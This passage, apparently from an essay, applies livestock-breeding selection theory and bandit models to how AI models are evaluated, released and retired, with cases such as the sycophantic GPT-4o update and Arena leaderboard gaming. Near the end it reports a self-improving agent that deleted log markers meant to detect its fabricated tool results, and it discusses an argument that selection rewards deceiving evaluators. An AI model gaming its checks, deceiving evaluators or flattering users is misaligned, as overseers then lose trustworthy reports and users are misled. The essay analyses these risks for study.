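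A developer may also have few candidates to choose from. An i of 2 means taking roughly the top 5% of a large group. The best of three candidates scores, on average, only about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, so the developer would gain less than half as much per generation as the breeders in the example. The equation also predicts only an average, so it doesn't distinguish a mistake that slightly reduces milk yield from one that harms many people before anyone notices.

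### What dairy breeders gained by not waiting

Bulls give no milk, so breeders used to judge a bull by the milk of his daughters. *Strategy for Applying Genome-Wide Selection in Dairy Cattle* (Schaeffer, 2006, February draft) sets out the timetable for Canadian Holsteins. Breeders mated elite cows in month 0, and the bull calves were born in month 9. They test-mated the young bulls in month 21, the daughters were born in month 30, and the daughters calved and began giving milk in month 54. Breeders kept or culled each bull in month 64, when his daughters had finished their first season of milk. Testing one bull cost about 50,000 Canadian dollars, so a company that tested 500 a year and kept 20 would spend about 1.25 million for each bull it kept.

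The alternative was to predict a bull's merit from his DNA. Geneticists look at thousands of markers, which are places where the DNA of cattle commonly differs. They use animals with known milk records to estimate how much each version of a marker raises or lowers milk production. They can then add up these effects for a newborn calf to predict his merit before he has daughters.

Schaeffer applied the breeder's equation to both methods. He made separate calculations for the fathers of bulls, the mothers of bulls, the fathers of cows and the mothers of cows, because breeders choose some of these groups more carefully than others.

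| Parents chosen | Intensity | Accuracy, waiting | Years, waiting | Accuracy, early | Years, early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fathers of bulls | 2.06 | 0.99 | 10 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Fathers of cows | 1.40 | 0.75 | 6 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Mothers of bulls | 2.42 | 0.60 | 5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Mothers of cows | 0.27 | 0.50 | 3 | 0.50 | 3 |

Multiplying intensity by accuracy and adding up the four rows gives 4.68 for waiting and 4.55 for choosing early, so each round of early choices produces slightly less gain. But the intervals add up to 24 years for waiting and 6 for choosing early. These shorter intervals account for all of the increase in predicted gain, from 0.195 to 0.758 standard deviations a year, or almost four times as much. The journal version that August, *Strategy for applying genome-wide selection in dairy cattle* (2006), gave a more cautious estimate of a twofold increase, with 92% lower costs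 for proving bulls.

The cautious figure was about right. The United States published its first official DNA-based evaluations in January 2009. *Changes in genetic selection differentials and generation intervals* (García-Ruiz, Cole and colleagues, 2016) reports that seven years after genomic selection began there, the generation interval for fathers of bulls had fallen from about seven years to less than two and a half. Yearly gains in milk, fat and protein had risen by about 50 to 100%. Gains in fertility, length of productive life and udder health, which depend only weakly on inheritance, had risen three- to fourfold.

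Some of the improvement probably had other causes. *Genomic selection in United States dairy cattle* (Wiggans and Carrillo, 2022) reports that the yearly gain in net merit, an estimate of the lifetime profit a bull's genes bring, was $13 for bulls entering service in 2000–2004, $40 in 2005–2009 and $85 since 2011. The gain had already tripled before breeders could choose bulls on official DNA predictions. *Changes in Genetic Trends and Herd Statistics for Dairy Cattle* (Guinan, 2021) notes that the four-group calculation assumes a closed population, which fits elite herds, and predicts faster progress than commercial herds achieve.

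Doublet, Croiseau and colleagues (2019) found in *The impact of genomic selection on genetic diversity and genetic gain* that generation intervals in France fell by factors of 1.7, 1.9 and 2 in Montbéliarde, Normande and Holstein bulls. If nothing else had changed, yearly genetic gains would have risen by 70, 90 and 100%, but they rose by 50, 71 and 33%. Choosing early increased yearly gains in all three breeds, but by less than the shorter intervals alone would suggest.

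Cole (2025) says in *How genomics transformed intensive dairy genetic improvement* that generation intervals (L) are close to their biological minimum, so further progress has to come mostly from the other terms.

### Predictions go out of date

Dairy breeders who use DNA predictions still have to record milk production. A DNA marker is usually near the gene that matters, not part of it. Each generation reshuffles the DNA, which can separate the marker from the gene and make the marker a less reliable guide. Wiggans and Carrillo say breeders need new records to re-estimate the marker effects.

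Hollifield, Lourenco and colleagues (2021), in *Determining the stability of accuracy of genomic estimated breeding values*, measured this decay in commercial pigs and found that more data slowed it. They fitted predictions to the records of generations 1 to 4 and applied them, without adding later records, to generations 5 to 9. For a growth trait with many records, accuracy fell from 0.55 to 0.42. For a trait related to litter size, with about a sixth as many records and much weaker inheritance, it fell from 0.46 to 0.22. These figures imply that predictions kept about 93% of their accuracy per generation for growth and 83% for the other trait.

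Following up some of the animals or plants seems to matter more than which ones the breeder follows up. Neyhart, Tiede and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating Methods of Updating Training Data in Long-Term Genomewide Selection*, simulated 15 rounds of barley breeding. In each round, the breeder chose 100 of 1,000 candidates as parents and grew 150 in trials to update the predictions. The 150 could be the best-looking candidates, the worst-looking, a mixture, or a random sample. Including the best-looking candidates helped in the short run. In the long run, all the methods did about equally well except never updating, which did worse. Keeping only recent records was slightly better than keeping them all.

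In that simulation, the field results arrive too late to help the breeder decide which of the tested plants should become parents, but the breeder uses them to correct the next round of predictions. Late results can therefore still improve later choices.

Selection also makes old estimates wrong. Gene variants that are good for two traits spread first, and those left tend to be good for one trait and bad for the other. *Breeding Dairy Cattle for Female Fertility and Production* traces this argument to the geneticist Douglas Falconer in 1960. The spread of heritable merit can shrink too. Misztal and Lourenco's talk, *Positive and Negative Impacts of Genomic Selection*, gave the example of a broiler chicken population in which heritability for growth (the share of the variation due to inheritance) started at 0.30. Their new estimate was 0.14, and the company confirmed it.

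AI developers have less evidence than cattle breeders for checking how well early signals predict later results. The American cattle database held more than 6.5 million DNA profiles in 2022, and breeders had milk records going back generations. The Opus line from 4.5 to 5.5 has six released models. That is too few to learn which release-day scores predict harm a year later, especially as the outcomes of most are still incomplete. A developer has many more unreleased variants, but the public never uses them, so it can't learn how they would have turned out.

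### What happens to traits nobody scores

Breeders combine the traits they care about into an index, a weighted sum of scores, and choose the animals with the highest totals. A trait outside the index still changes if it shares genes with traits inside it:

yearly change in the unscored trait = i × r × g × σ ÷ L

Here g is the genetic correlation between the unscored trait and the score breeders select on, and σ is now the spread of the unscored trait. If g is −0.3 for the two breeders from before, the patient one loses 0.09 a year on the unscored trait and the quick one loses 0.18, so choosing early doubles this loss as well as the gain in the score.

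The breeding of American Holsteins is a long-running example of choosing successors before the results are in. *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* (Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues, 2019) reports that yearly milk per cow rose by 79% between 1964 and 2004, from 6,309 to 11,324 kg. Over the same years, the time a cow needed to conceive grew by about 30 days. Since 1964, the University of Minnesota had kept an unselected group of Holsteins and a group selected for milk under the same management. Neither milk nor fertility changed in the unselected group, while the selected group followed the national trend in both. This is very good evidence that selection for milk caused the loss of fertility. Nobody had selected for lower fertility, and the country had no genetic evaluation of that trait until 2003.

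Misztal and Lourenco (2024), in *Potential negative effects of genomic selection*, think faster selection makes such losses harder to mask. Better feed, housing and veterinary care used to make up for part of the decline, but farmers don't improve these faster when breeders speed up. Suppose better care adds 0.12 a year to the unscored trait. The trait then rises by 0.03 a year with the patient breeder, so farmers see no problem, but falls by 0.06 with the quick one. Their evidence that this is happening is thin, mostly unofficial industry reports of problems such as poorer sow survival and more calf deaths, but the arithmetic behind the worry is sound.

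Scoring the trait can reverse the decline. García-Ruiz and colleagues found that fertility, productive life and udder health had been declining in Holsteins but improved quickly under genomic selection. But this works only if breeders have enough records of the trait. In a pig example from their talk, Misztal and Lourenco put the gain per generation at 0.65 standard deviations for growth and 0.02 for the number of piglets born dead. When a declining trait is hard to record, they suggest scoring a more general trait that reflects it, such as survival. They also warn that a correction takes time to affect the animals farmers buy.

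There are many scores for AI models on coding and science questions, but few records of what happened to the people who relied on the models' answers. A developer could include both in its index and still make most of its progress on the question scores.

### Faults too rare or too slow to see early

Some faults are too rare to give a useful early signal. If a fault occurs independently with probability p in each use, the chance of seeing none in n uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when n ≈ 3 ÷ p, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three: after n uses without a fault, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 ÷ n.

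To show that a fault occurs less than once in 100,000 uses, a tester needs about 300,000 trials without a fault. If one fault turns up, the tester needs about 474,000 in total. To compare a model that fails once in 100,000 uses with one that fails twice, a tester needs more than two million trials of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

A hospital group that writes 500 discharge letters a day would need 600 days to collect 300,000. At the recent pace of Opus releases, a model line would gain ten new models in that time. In the first 60 days, the hospital group would collect 30,000 letters, enough to rule out only fault rates above 1 in 10,000. A rate of 1 in 10,000 may be far too high if the fault kills people.

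A developer can run 300,000 automated trials much faster than a hospital can write letters, so its ability to detect rare faults depends partly on its testing budget. But the rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use and that the tester recognises every fault. If a doctor has to read each letter to find the errors, generating letters faster doesn't help much.

A larger study can't detect slow harms any sooner. A wrong instruction in a discharge letter may send a patient back to hospital six months later, and doctors who rely on drafts may get worse at writing their own over several years. Following half a million patients for a week can give exact results for that week, but it can't show how many will return to hospital in the sixth month.

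Productive life, or how long a cow lasts, is a similar trait for cattle breeders because they can't measure it until she is old. They can now predict it for a newborn calf because they have lifetime records of earlier cows and DNA from those cows or their relatives. People can therefore select early against a harm that is slow to appear, but only after someone has waited for the outcome at least once, and only while what they learned still holds.

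### Choosing while results are still coming in

Choosing early shortens a breeder's generation interval, but a buyer who does so doesn't make the developer release its next model sooner. The buyer also has to use some model while testing.

Mathematicians study this as a bandit problem, named after slot machines. A player repeatedly chooses among several machines with unknown average payoffs. Trying an uncertain machine may lose money, but the player learns more about how well it pays. The usual measure of failure is regret, the difference between what the best single machine would have paid and what the player received.

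Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) study the effect of late results in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*. Suppose each machine's payoffs come from a fixed distribution and every result takes τ (tau) rounds to arrive. They prove that the player can keep expected regret to what it would be without delay, plus at most τ times the sum of the gaps between the best machine's average payoff and each of the others'. Because this addition has a fixed limit, it matters less as play goes on. To achieve this, the player stores incoming results in a separate queue for each machine and feeds them to an ordinary bandit algorithm as though they had arrived immediately.

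The result is worse if payoffs can change in any way, even as if an opponent were setting them, because delay then multiplies the guaranteed limit on regret. For standard methods, whose regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, a delay of τ rounds multiplies the limit by about √(τ + 1), so a delay of three rounds roughly doubles the limit. A model with frozen weights on a steady task is close to the first case, while a service whose provider changes the model without changing its name is closer to this one.

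Waiting for results does little harm in the long run only if the same models stay available. Suppose a clinic writes one letter a day. Model A's letters are acceptable 90% of the time and model B's 80%, and it takes 84 days to find out whether a letter was acceptable. The delay adds at most 84 × 0.1 = 8.4 unacceptable letters, which is almost nothing over ten years. But if both models disappear after 60 days, no result arrives in time, and the clinic may as well toss a coin each day. On average, this produces three more unacceptable letters than always using A. The clinic then has to choose between two new models and incurs this kind of loss again.

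### Options that expire

*Mortal Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chakrabarti, Kumar and colleagues, 2008) drops the assumption that options last. Its example is online advertising, where campaigns end and new ones begin, and there are more advertisements than anyone could test properly while they run. The paper assumes that each option expires at random, with the same chance in every round, and that new options keep arriving, with payoffs drawn independently from a known distribution.

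In the simplest version, one trial reveals an option's payoff exactly. The best rule is then to try new options until one meets a set threshold, and to stay with that one until it expires. If payoffs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and options last N rounds on average, the best threshold and the highest achievable average payoff both equal √N ÷ (√N + 1). This is 0.91 when N is 100, 0.67 when N is 4, and 0.5 when N is 1, which is the same as choosing at random. The loss per round never shrinks towards zero, as it does in an ordinary bandit problem, because the options the player has learned about keep expiring.

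When payoffs are noisy and one trial isn't enough to judge an option, the paper proposes trying each new option a limited number of times and dropping it as soon as it can no longer reach the bar. This method did considerably better than standard bandit methods in the paper's simulations, including one based on real advertising data.

A buyer whose options are short-lived should therefore accept a merely good model, because a long search for an excellent one would use up the time left to benefit from it. How long a model stays available relative to the length of a trial matters more than when the next model is released. Anthropic normally promises to keep a model available for at least a year, which is a little over four of the hospital's twelve-week trials. The lag ratio for Opus is 1.4, so a successor always arrives before the hospital has finished testing, but the hospital can still use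 its results to choose clearly better than chance. It could not do so with an overlap of only 16 days, like the one DeepSeek offered on its API for V3.1-Terminus.

### When results on a withdrawn model still help

Chakrabarti and colleagues assume that the player learns nothing from an expired advertisement about the next one. Models in the same line resemble each other, so a buyer who uses old results can do better than the paper's limit.

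How well an old study applies to a new model depends on how much the new model inherits from the old one. Suppose a thorough study of a model has accuracy r, and a fraction c of that accuracy carries over at each replacement. The study's accuracy for the model k versions later is then r × cᵏ. If r is 0.9 and c is 0.8, that is 0.72 for the next version and 0.58 for the one after. A quick test of the newest model with an accuracy of 0.6 would be less accurate than a study that is one version old and slightly more accurate than one that is two versions old. A buyer who has both a quick test and an old study should combine them.

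Nobody has measured c for most traits of AI models, and it surely differs between traits. For DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp, it must have been close to 1 for general knowledge, but it is unknown for resistance to hijacking. An evaluator can roughly estimate c by repeating a small part of the old study on the new model. If the new answers differ a lot from the old ones, the rest of the old study is probably out of date too.

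To help with a choice between the models now on offer, the old results must also favour one over another. Suppose one hospital finishes its study of model A and another finishes its study of a rival, P, after both models have been replaced. If A made fewer serious errors and c is high, A's successor is likely to be the better choice. But if the two models on sale both descend from A, the study of A gives no reason to prefer one to the other, though it may give a reason to avoid both. For example, a fault traced to the base model that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share would count against both.

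Old results can be useful even when c is zero. If someone kept the early scores of the withdrawn models, the late results show which of those scores predicted real outcomes. Breeders do the same when they re-estimate marker effects from the records of animals that have already been replaced. This works only if testers give the new models the same early tests. A developer that drops an old benchmark because every model now passes it can no longer use what the late results show about that benchmark's scores.

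## What users and developers select on early signals

Late results are useful only if someone acts on them, and a developer finishing its next model has plenty of quicker evidence to act on instead. This suggests that the fastest selectors have the most influence over what models become. The argument runs as follows:

1. Selectors differ in response time. A developer can compare variants of a model within days, but users need months to learn some of its traits.
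2. A judgement can affect a successor only if the developer gets it before settling what the successor will be like.
3. Release intervals are short, about 60 days in the Opus line since late 2025.
4. So each successor owes more to signals that arrive in days than to lessons that take months.

The conclusion is an inference. Developers rarely publish how much weight they give to each kind of evidence, so outsiders can't check it directly.

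### Do slow lessons arrive too late?

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the checks the company makes before it updates the model in ChatGPT, its chat app. OpenAI runs stored test questions and safety tests, and its own experts try the model by hand. It also runs A/B tests, in which a small number of users get the new model and OpenAI looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences and how much they use the model. These checks can be done quickly, but they can't show whether people who followed the model's advice were better off six months later.

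The claim about deadlines is weaker, because developers can apply lessons that take a long time to learn to later models. Suppose users need six months to discover a fault and the developer releases a model every two months. Users discover a fault in the January model in July, too late for the developer to fix it in the March, May and July models, but in time for September's. Over a long series of releases, the developer always has some of these lessons to use, though they concern a model several versions old.

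This objection doesn't address one large difference between quick and slow evidence. A developer can run dozens of variants through a quick test and keep the best, but only the variant it releases will have users for six months. Slow evidence therefore gives it one result per release and can't show how the rejected variants would have turned out. In the breeder's equation, the best of 27 candidates scores about two standard deviations above the average, while having only one candidate allows no selection.

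A narrower version of the argument therefore holds. Developers use quick signals to choose which of the available variants becomes the next model. Slower evidence can change what they try to build or which tests they run, but only some versions later. This is a problem only where the two kinds of evidence would lead to different choices. If users always gave the highest ratings to the model that did them the most good, choosing on ratings would do no harm.

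### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI put GPT-4o into ChatGPT in May 2024 and made five major updates to it within a year, all under the same name. The one it began rolling out on 24 April 2025 made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI thinks this was caused by a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial by itself. One change added a training reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI says can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI also says the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

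Before release, the offline tests generally looked good and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy. The company had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because of a few people's impressions, and it chose to release it.

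The rollout finished on Friday. OpenAI watched early usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model gets before each conversation, to reduce the damage. On Monday, four days after the first users got the update, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

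OpenAI said in its first statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". But the episode is not a clear case of fast selection beating slow, because the correction was also fast. It took five days, and updates were about ten weeks apart, which gives a lag ratio of about 0.07. Users and OpenAI had therefore dealt with the fault long before another update was due.

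The experts' role also complicates the idea that the fastest selector wins. They reached their verdict before the release, and it was closer to the truth than the A/B test, but it did not prevail because they had only an impression to offer. Early signals that come as numbers seem to have had an advantage over those that don't, at least in this decision.

The four days show how quickly people notice an obvious fault in a product they use constantly. If the update had made GPT-4o only slightly more flattering, users might still have rated it higher in the trial without anyone complaining afterwards. Several such updates could have produced a very sycophantic model without prompting complaints at any stage. There is no evidence that this happened, but OpenAI says it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before April.

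OpenAI could roll back the model because it still had the old version. It also promised to test later models for sycophancy before release and to let behaviour problems block a launch, even when the evidence for them was people's impressions. This is a good way to apply a lesson from one model to the next, because OpenAI can then check every variant for a fault it had to learn about from the public.

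### Whether users could keep GPT-4o

Users had less control over how long GPT-4o lasted. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025 when it launched GPT-5, with no overlap between the two models. According to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked for the model back. It returned only for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

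GPT-4o stayed for about six months. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. The company said that most use had moved to GPT-5.2 and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

Most users could not have chosen GPT-4o, because only paid subscribers had the menu for choosing a model, as Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) points out. If one user in twenty pays and the 0.1% counts everybody, then 2% of those with a choice were choosing GPT-4o on a given day, and they had to pick it over a newer default. That is still a small minority, which suggests that most subscribers were content to move or didn't care enough to resist. It doesn't show that they had compared the models and preferred GPT-5.2. The 0.1% also amounts to 100,000 people for every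 100 million users.

Two studies looked at the protests, which users organised under the name Keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found two main reasons for the resistance. Some users had built the model into their work and felt less productive without it, while others were attached to it as a companion and felt grief and betrayal. The study also found that taking away users' choice of model turned private complaints into a public protest about fairness and autonomy.

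*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted the movement's posts by theme. About 30% of the posts it could classify, or 17,335, were about either people's experiences with GPT-4o or OpenAI's response and whether users could trust it. Another 11% were about the campaign itself, and just under 10% were about users' rights and the governance of AI. The posts can explain the protest, but they came only from people who cared enough to post and don't show how common such feelings were among users generally.

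This is mixed evidence on whether users can select models. Users got GPT-4o back within a day, but only because OpenAI agreed. They couldn't copy the weights, so they couldn't keep the model in ChatGPT when OpenAI changed its mind again. OpenAI left GPT-4o available through its API at first. In the days before the retirement, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that people were making their own substitutes.

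OpenAI also sets the overlap for companies and universities, which can turn on selected older models for "a limited transition period", according to its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. GPT-5.1 had an even shorter life in ChatGPT than its predecessor. According to *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 on 11 March 2026, about three months after releasing GPT-5.2.

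Users may have had more success in preserving GPT-4o's traits than in preserving GPT-4o itself. OpenAI says their feedback "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including their personality, their help with creative ideas and the controls for warmth and enthusiasm. In the terms of the Price equation, users influenced what the successors inherited, even though they lost the contest over market share. Some of them had been using GPT-4o for more than a year by August 2025, so this is good evidence for the objection that lessons learned slowly reach later models.

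There are two reasons to be cautious about this claim. OpenAI is its only source, and made it while explaining why users no longer needed the old model. People also notice warmth and conversational style within minutes, while a harm that builds up through long use is much harder for them to report, especially if it comes with attachment to the product. OpenAI had named emotional over-reliance as a safety concern after the April update, and the feedback it received in August came from the people who least wanted to give up the old model.

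### How quickly buyers move

Most of the public evidence on switching comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use models from many companies through one API. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) found that use of a new model there grows rapidly and then levels off within weeks. If it levels off after three weeks and the next model arrives after 60 days, these developers have a lag ratio of about 0.35. They respond before the next model arrives, but a trait that takes three months to appear cannot have affected their choice.

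Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, combined OpenRouter's data with data from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. They found that the leading models and their developers change often, and that no single model dominates every kind of use. More firms were using several models than before, but most still did the bulk of their work with one. Demirer and colleagues interpret this as firms experimenting with other models for a while without relying on several permanently.

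A model can take the lead without anyone switching to it. If all 100 users of model A stay with it and 300 newcomers choose model B, B becomes the leader. *Demand for LLMs* found that releases differ a great deal, with some mainly attracting new users and others mainly taking use away from existing models. Only the second kind of release shows people reconsidering an earlier choice.

A larger study of OpenRouter, covering 100 trillion tokens (the word fragments companies count to measure use), looked at how long users stay with a model. a16z's *The Cinderella Glass Slipper Effect* reports that some of a model's earliest users stay much longer than those who join later. According to a16z, these early users had a task no previous model could do, found a model that could do it, and had no reason to leave. Later arrivals are more often experimenting and move on to the next new model.

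If that is right, a model's early reputation matters for longer than it seems. People who adopt a model in its first weeks choose it on the evidence available then, and some keep using it long after better evidence is available. They may stay because they have found the model excellent over many months, or because they have built software around it and stopped looking at alternatives. Retention figures can't distinguish between these reasons, and they don't measure how many of the users who leave come back.

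The sources of the data call for some caution. OpenRouter supplied the records and worked on the large study with a16z, a venture capital firm that has an interest in how people see the AI market. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025), a talk notice, lists Fradkin as a principal economist at Amazon, which, like Microsoft, sells access to models. A later journal version by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis uses only OpenRouter data and still finds frequent turnover among the leaders. These ties don't make the findings wrong, but outsiders can't easily repeat the part that rests on Azure data.

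OpenRouter's customers can also switch models unusually easily. Lisk (2026) chose the marketplace for a student thesis, *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, partly because switching there is technically easy and prices are directly comparable. The OpenRouter figures are best read as the switching speed of buyers who face almost no obstacles. A hospital with a signed contract and trained staff would switch far more slowly.

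### The best of 27 variants

Developers can also use public votes to choose which variant of a model to release. Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena and then Arena, is a website where anyone can enter a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into scores. It assumes that the chance of one model beating another depends only on the difference between their scores, so a win over a strong opponent counts for more. Developers and the press follow the resulting ranking closely.

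Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined about two million votes on 243 models from 42 providers, cast between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected 5,800 of the site's comparisons between January and March 2025 to find models that companies were testing under false names. Before releasing its Llama 4 models, Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard, or 43 including the image leaderboard. Google had ten. The site did not require companies to publish the scores of variants they decided not to release.

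Every score contains some luck, so if a company tests several equally good variants and publishes only the highest score, that score will on average be too high. This selective publication violates the Bradley–Terry method's assumption that the results are a fair sample. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect, but their paper gives its size as about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another.

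The researchers also tried it on the real site. They entered the same model twice under different names, and it scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. Most of the researchers work at Cohere, which makes these models and competes on the leaderboard, as they disclose in the paper.

In *Our response*, Arena disputes much of this. It says the rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any provider could use them, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere. It objects that the researchers arbitrarily chose the spread of scores in their simulation, and that this spread determines the result. Arena estimates that a company testing 50 variants would gain about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that even this gain would disappear as new votes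 came in. It also says the difference between the two scores for the identical model was within the normal margin of error.

Arena is right that a 17-point gap between identical models is unremarkable, since each score had a margin of about 20 points either way. But a company that publishes its best result takes advantage of this kind of error. If those margins are the usual 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical models would score around 22 points too high. More votes per model reduce this error, which is largely why Arena's figure is lower. A false lead of 11 or 22 points is much less than 100, but it can move a model up several places in a crowded ranking.

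Fresh votes remove the effect of luck from a variant's score, but a company that picks the most popular of 27 variants still gets one that voters really do prefer. Arena regards this as the purpose of a good benchmark and says that any sizeable gain must come from real improvement. That is true only to the extent that voters can judge improvement from a pair of answers. A more reliable score strengthens selection for whatever pleases voters, whether or not it helps people over months of use.

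According to the press report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick model reached second place on an AI leaderboard in April 2025, which puzzled people who tried it and didn't find it that good. Meta had apparently entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed from the one users could get.

Singh and colleagues found a milder version of the same effect in an experiment. When they raised the share of Arena data in a small model's training mix from 0% to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test that resembles the site, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show what would happen on the leaderboard. The experiment does show how a developer can greatly improve a model's results on one kind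 of test without making the model much better in general.

The site has since changed some of its rules. Under the policy LMArena published on 8 September 2025, all providers may test several variants before release. LMArena marks a model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version, and it keeps a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 of the 243 models had effectively disappeared from the comparisons, while the official list of retired models named 47.

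But the September policy did not adopt their main proposals, which were to publish every variant's score and to limit each company to testing perhaps three at a time. Companies can still see the scores of unreleased models privately and withdraw any model whose score they don't like. The programmer Simon Willison had complained that Arena's first replies avoided this point. He argued that hiding the rejected scores encourages companies to game the system and hides useful evidence of how good each company is at building models.

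### Searching towards the wrong target

Testing more variants should help when the test measures the right thing. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) work out what happens when the test measures the wrong thing.

In their model, each member of a population does one of two things, *a* or *b*. In every generation, chance decides which of them works, and everyone who chose the other leaves no offspring. A line whose members all do the same thing will sooner or later die out. If *a* works with probability p, a line grows fastest when a fraction p of its members do *a*. When a fraction f do so instead, the growth it loses per generation is

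loss = p × ln(p ÷ f) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) ÷ (1 − f))

Suppose p has just changed from 0.4 to 0.6. A small part of the population already behaves correctly for the new conditions, and the rest is still at 0.4. In each generation, the members at 0.4 produce n variants of their behaviour, each a random distance closer to a target. An evaluator keeps the variant closest to the target, and learning then closes a little more of the gap.

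If the evaluator's target is the correct value, 0.6, more variants mean faster progress. If the target is wrong, the searching line approaches it just as fast, and more variants still speed it up, but its real loss never disappears, however long it searches. The population as a whole does recover, because the part that behaved correctly from the start slowly outgrows the rest. The speed of this recovery depends on how bad the error is.

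With Lo and Zhao's illustrative settings, the loss the evaluator sees halves about every 0.84 generations with one variant and every 0.49 with ten. The table applies their formulas to three wrong targets. The last column is the long-run average.

| Evaluator's target (correct: 0.60) | Searching line's lasting loss, as a share of its loss at the start | Generations for the population to halve its loss |
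|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | 1% | 420 |
| 0.55 | 6% | 68 |
| 0.30 | 237% | 1.8 |

A slightly wrong target is therefore still very useful. Searching towards 0.55 removes 94% of the original loss, but searching towards 0.30 is worse than not searching. Real outcomes also correct the large error quickly, while the small one can last for hundreds of generations. The April update to GPT-4o loosely fits this pattern, because its fault was so obvious that users exposed it within days.

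Some of the assumptions make the result too pessimistic for AI. Lo and Zhao's evaluator never revises its target, whereas OpenAI changed its tests after a single weekend of problems. Other assumptions make the result too optimistic. In their model, every variant moves towards the target, and the outcomes that correct the population arrive in every generation without delay. Recovery also requires at least one line that has behaved correctly throughout. Without one, the population stays at the wrong target permanently, because the model has no mutations to introduce the right behaviour. So here too, late correction depends on a rival or an older version that lacks the fault.

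Lo and Zhao mention a real case from the Darwin Gödel Machine. Its evaluators used markers in its logs to detect when it had made up the result of running a tool, and one of its descendants got a perfect score by removing the markers.

### When deceiving the evaluator pays

Harris asks the same kind of question about deception. He supposes that a program's fitness, the computing that humans allot to its descendants, has two parts that add together:

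fitness = contribution from capability + contribution from deceiving the evaluators

As before, a ceiling on fitness and η-locking make average fitness converge on the highest reachable value. Harris proves that capability and deception must then each converge on their own highest values. The highest possible fitness is the sum of these two maximums, so if deception stayed below its maximum by some amount, fitness would stay at least that far below its own.

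The proof requires capability and deception to be independent, meaning that any level of one can occur with any level of the other and that descendants inherit them separately. It also requires deception to help a program at every level of capability. In practice, evaluators may discard a model they catch deceiving them, in which case deception would hurt it, or deception might succeed only in very capable models. Harris also leaves out the possibility that programs and humans change their strategies in response to each other.

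The theorem also gives no timescale. Suppose two programs are equally capable, with a fitness of 10 each, and deception adds 0.1 to one of them. The ratio of deceptive to honest programs would then double about every 70 generations. At one generation every 60 days, each doubling would take more than eleven years. But a developer that tests a new batch of variants every day could complete 70 rounds in ten weeks. The worry is therefore more serious for selection inside companies than for competition between released models, if the same evaluators keep rewarding the same trick.

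Harris suggests allocating computing power by automatic tests instead of human judgement, which would remove the reward for deceiving people. He accepts that programs could still exploit the tests, as the descendant that deleted its log markers did. The proposal also works only for qualities that people already know how to test automatically, and they can't yet test this way whether a discharge letter caused a patient to return to hospital months later.

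## How far evaluation runs behind the models

Medical researchers study what happens when doctors and patients rely on AI models, but the models are often old by the time the studies appear. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) measured this delay in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*. They collected 11,628 records about language models, dated January 2023 to June 2026, from PubMed, the main index of medical research. In 5,775 of these, the title or abstract named a model whose release they could date. For each one, they calculated the evaluation lag, the time from the release of the newest model named to the publication of the paper.

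The average evaluation lag rose from 1.33 quarters (about four months) at the start of 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about eighteen months) in spring 2026. At its recent pace, the Opus line would have about nine releases in eighteen months. Hospitals and regulators then need more time to act on what they read.

### Why the lag grows

Some of this growth would have happened even if researchers had changed nothing. When a developer stops updating a family of models, researchers who keep testing it fall further behind as the models age.

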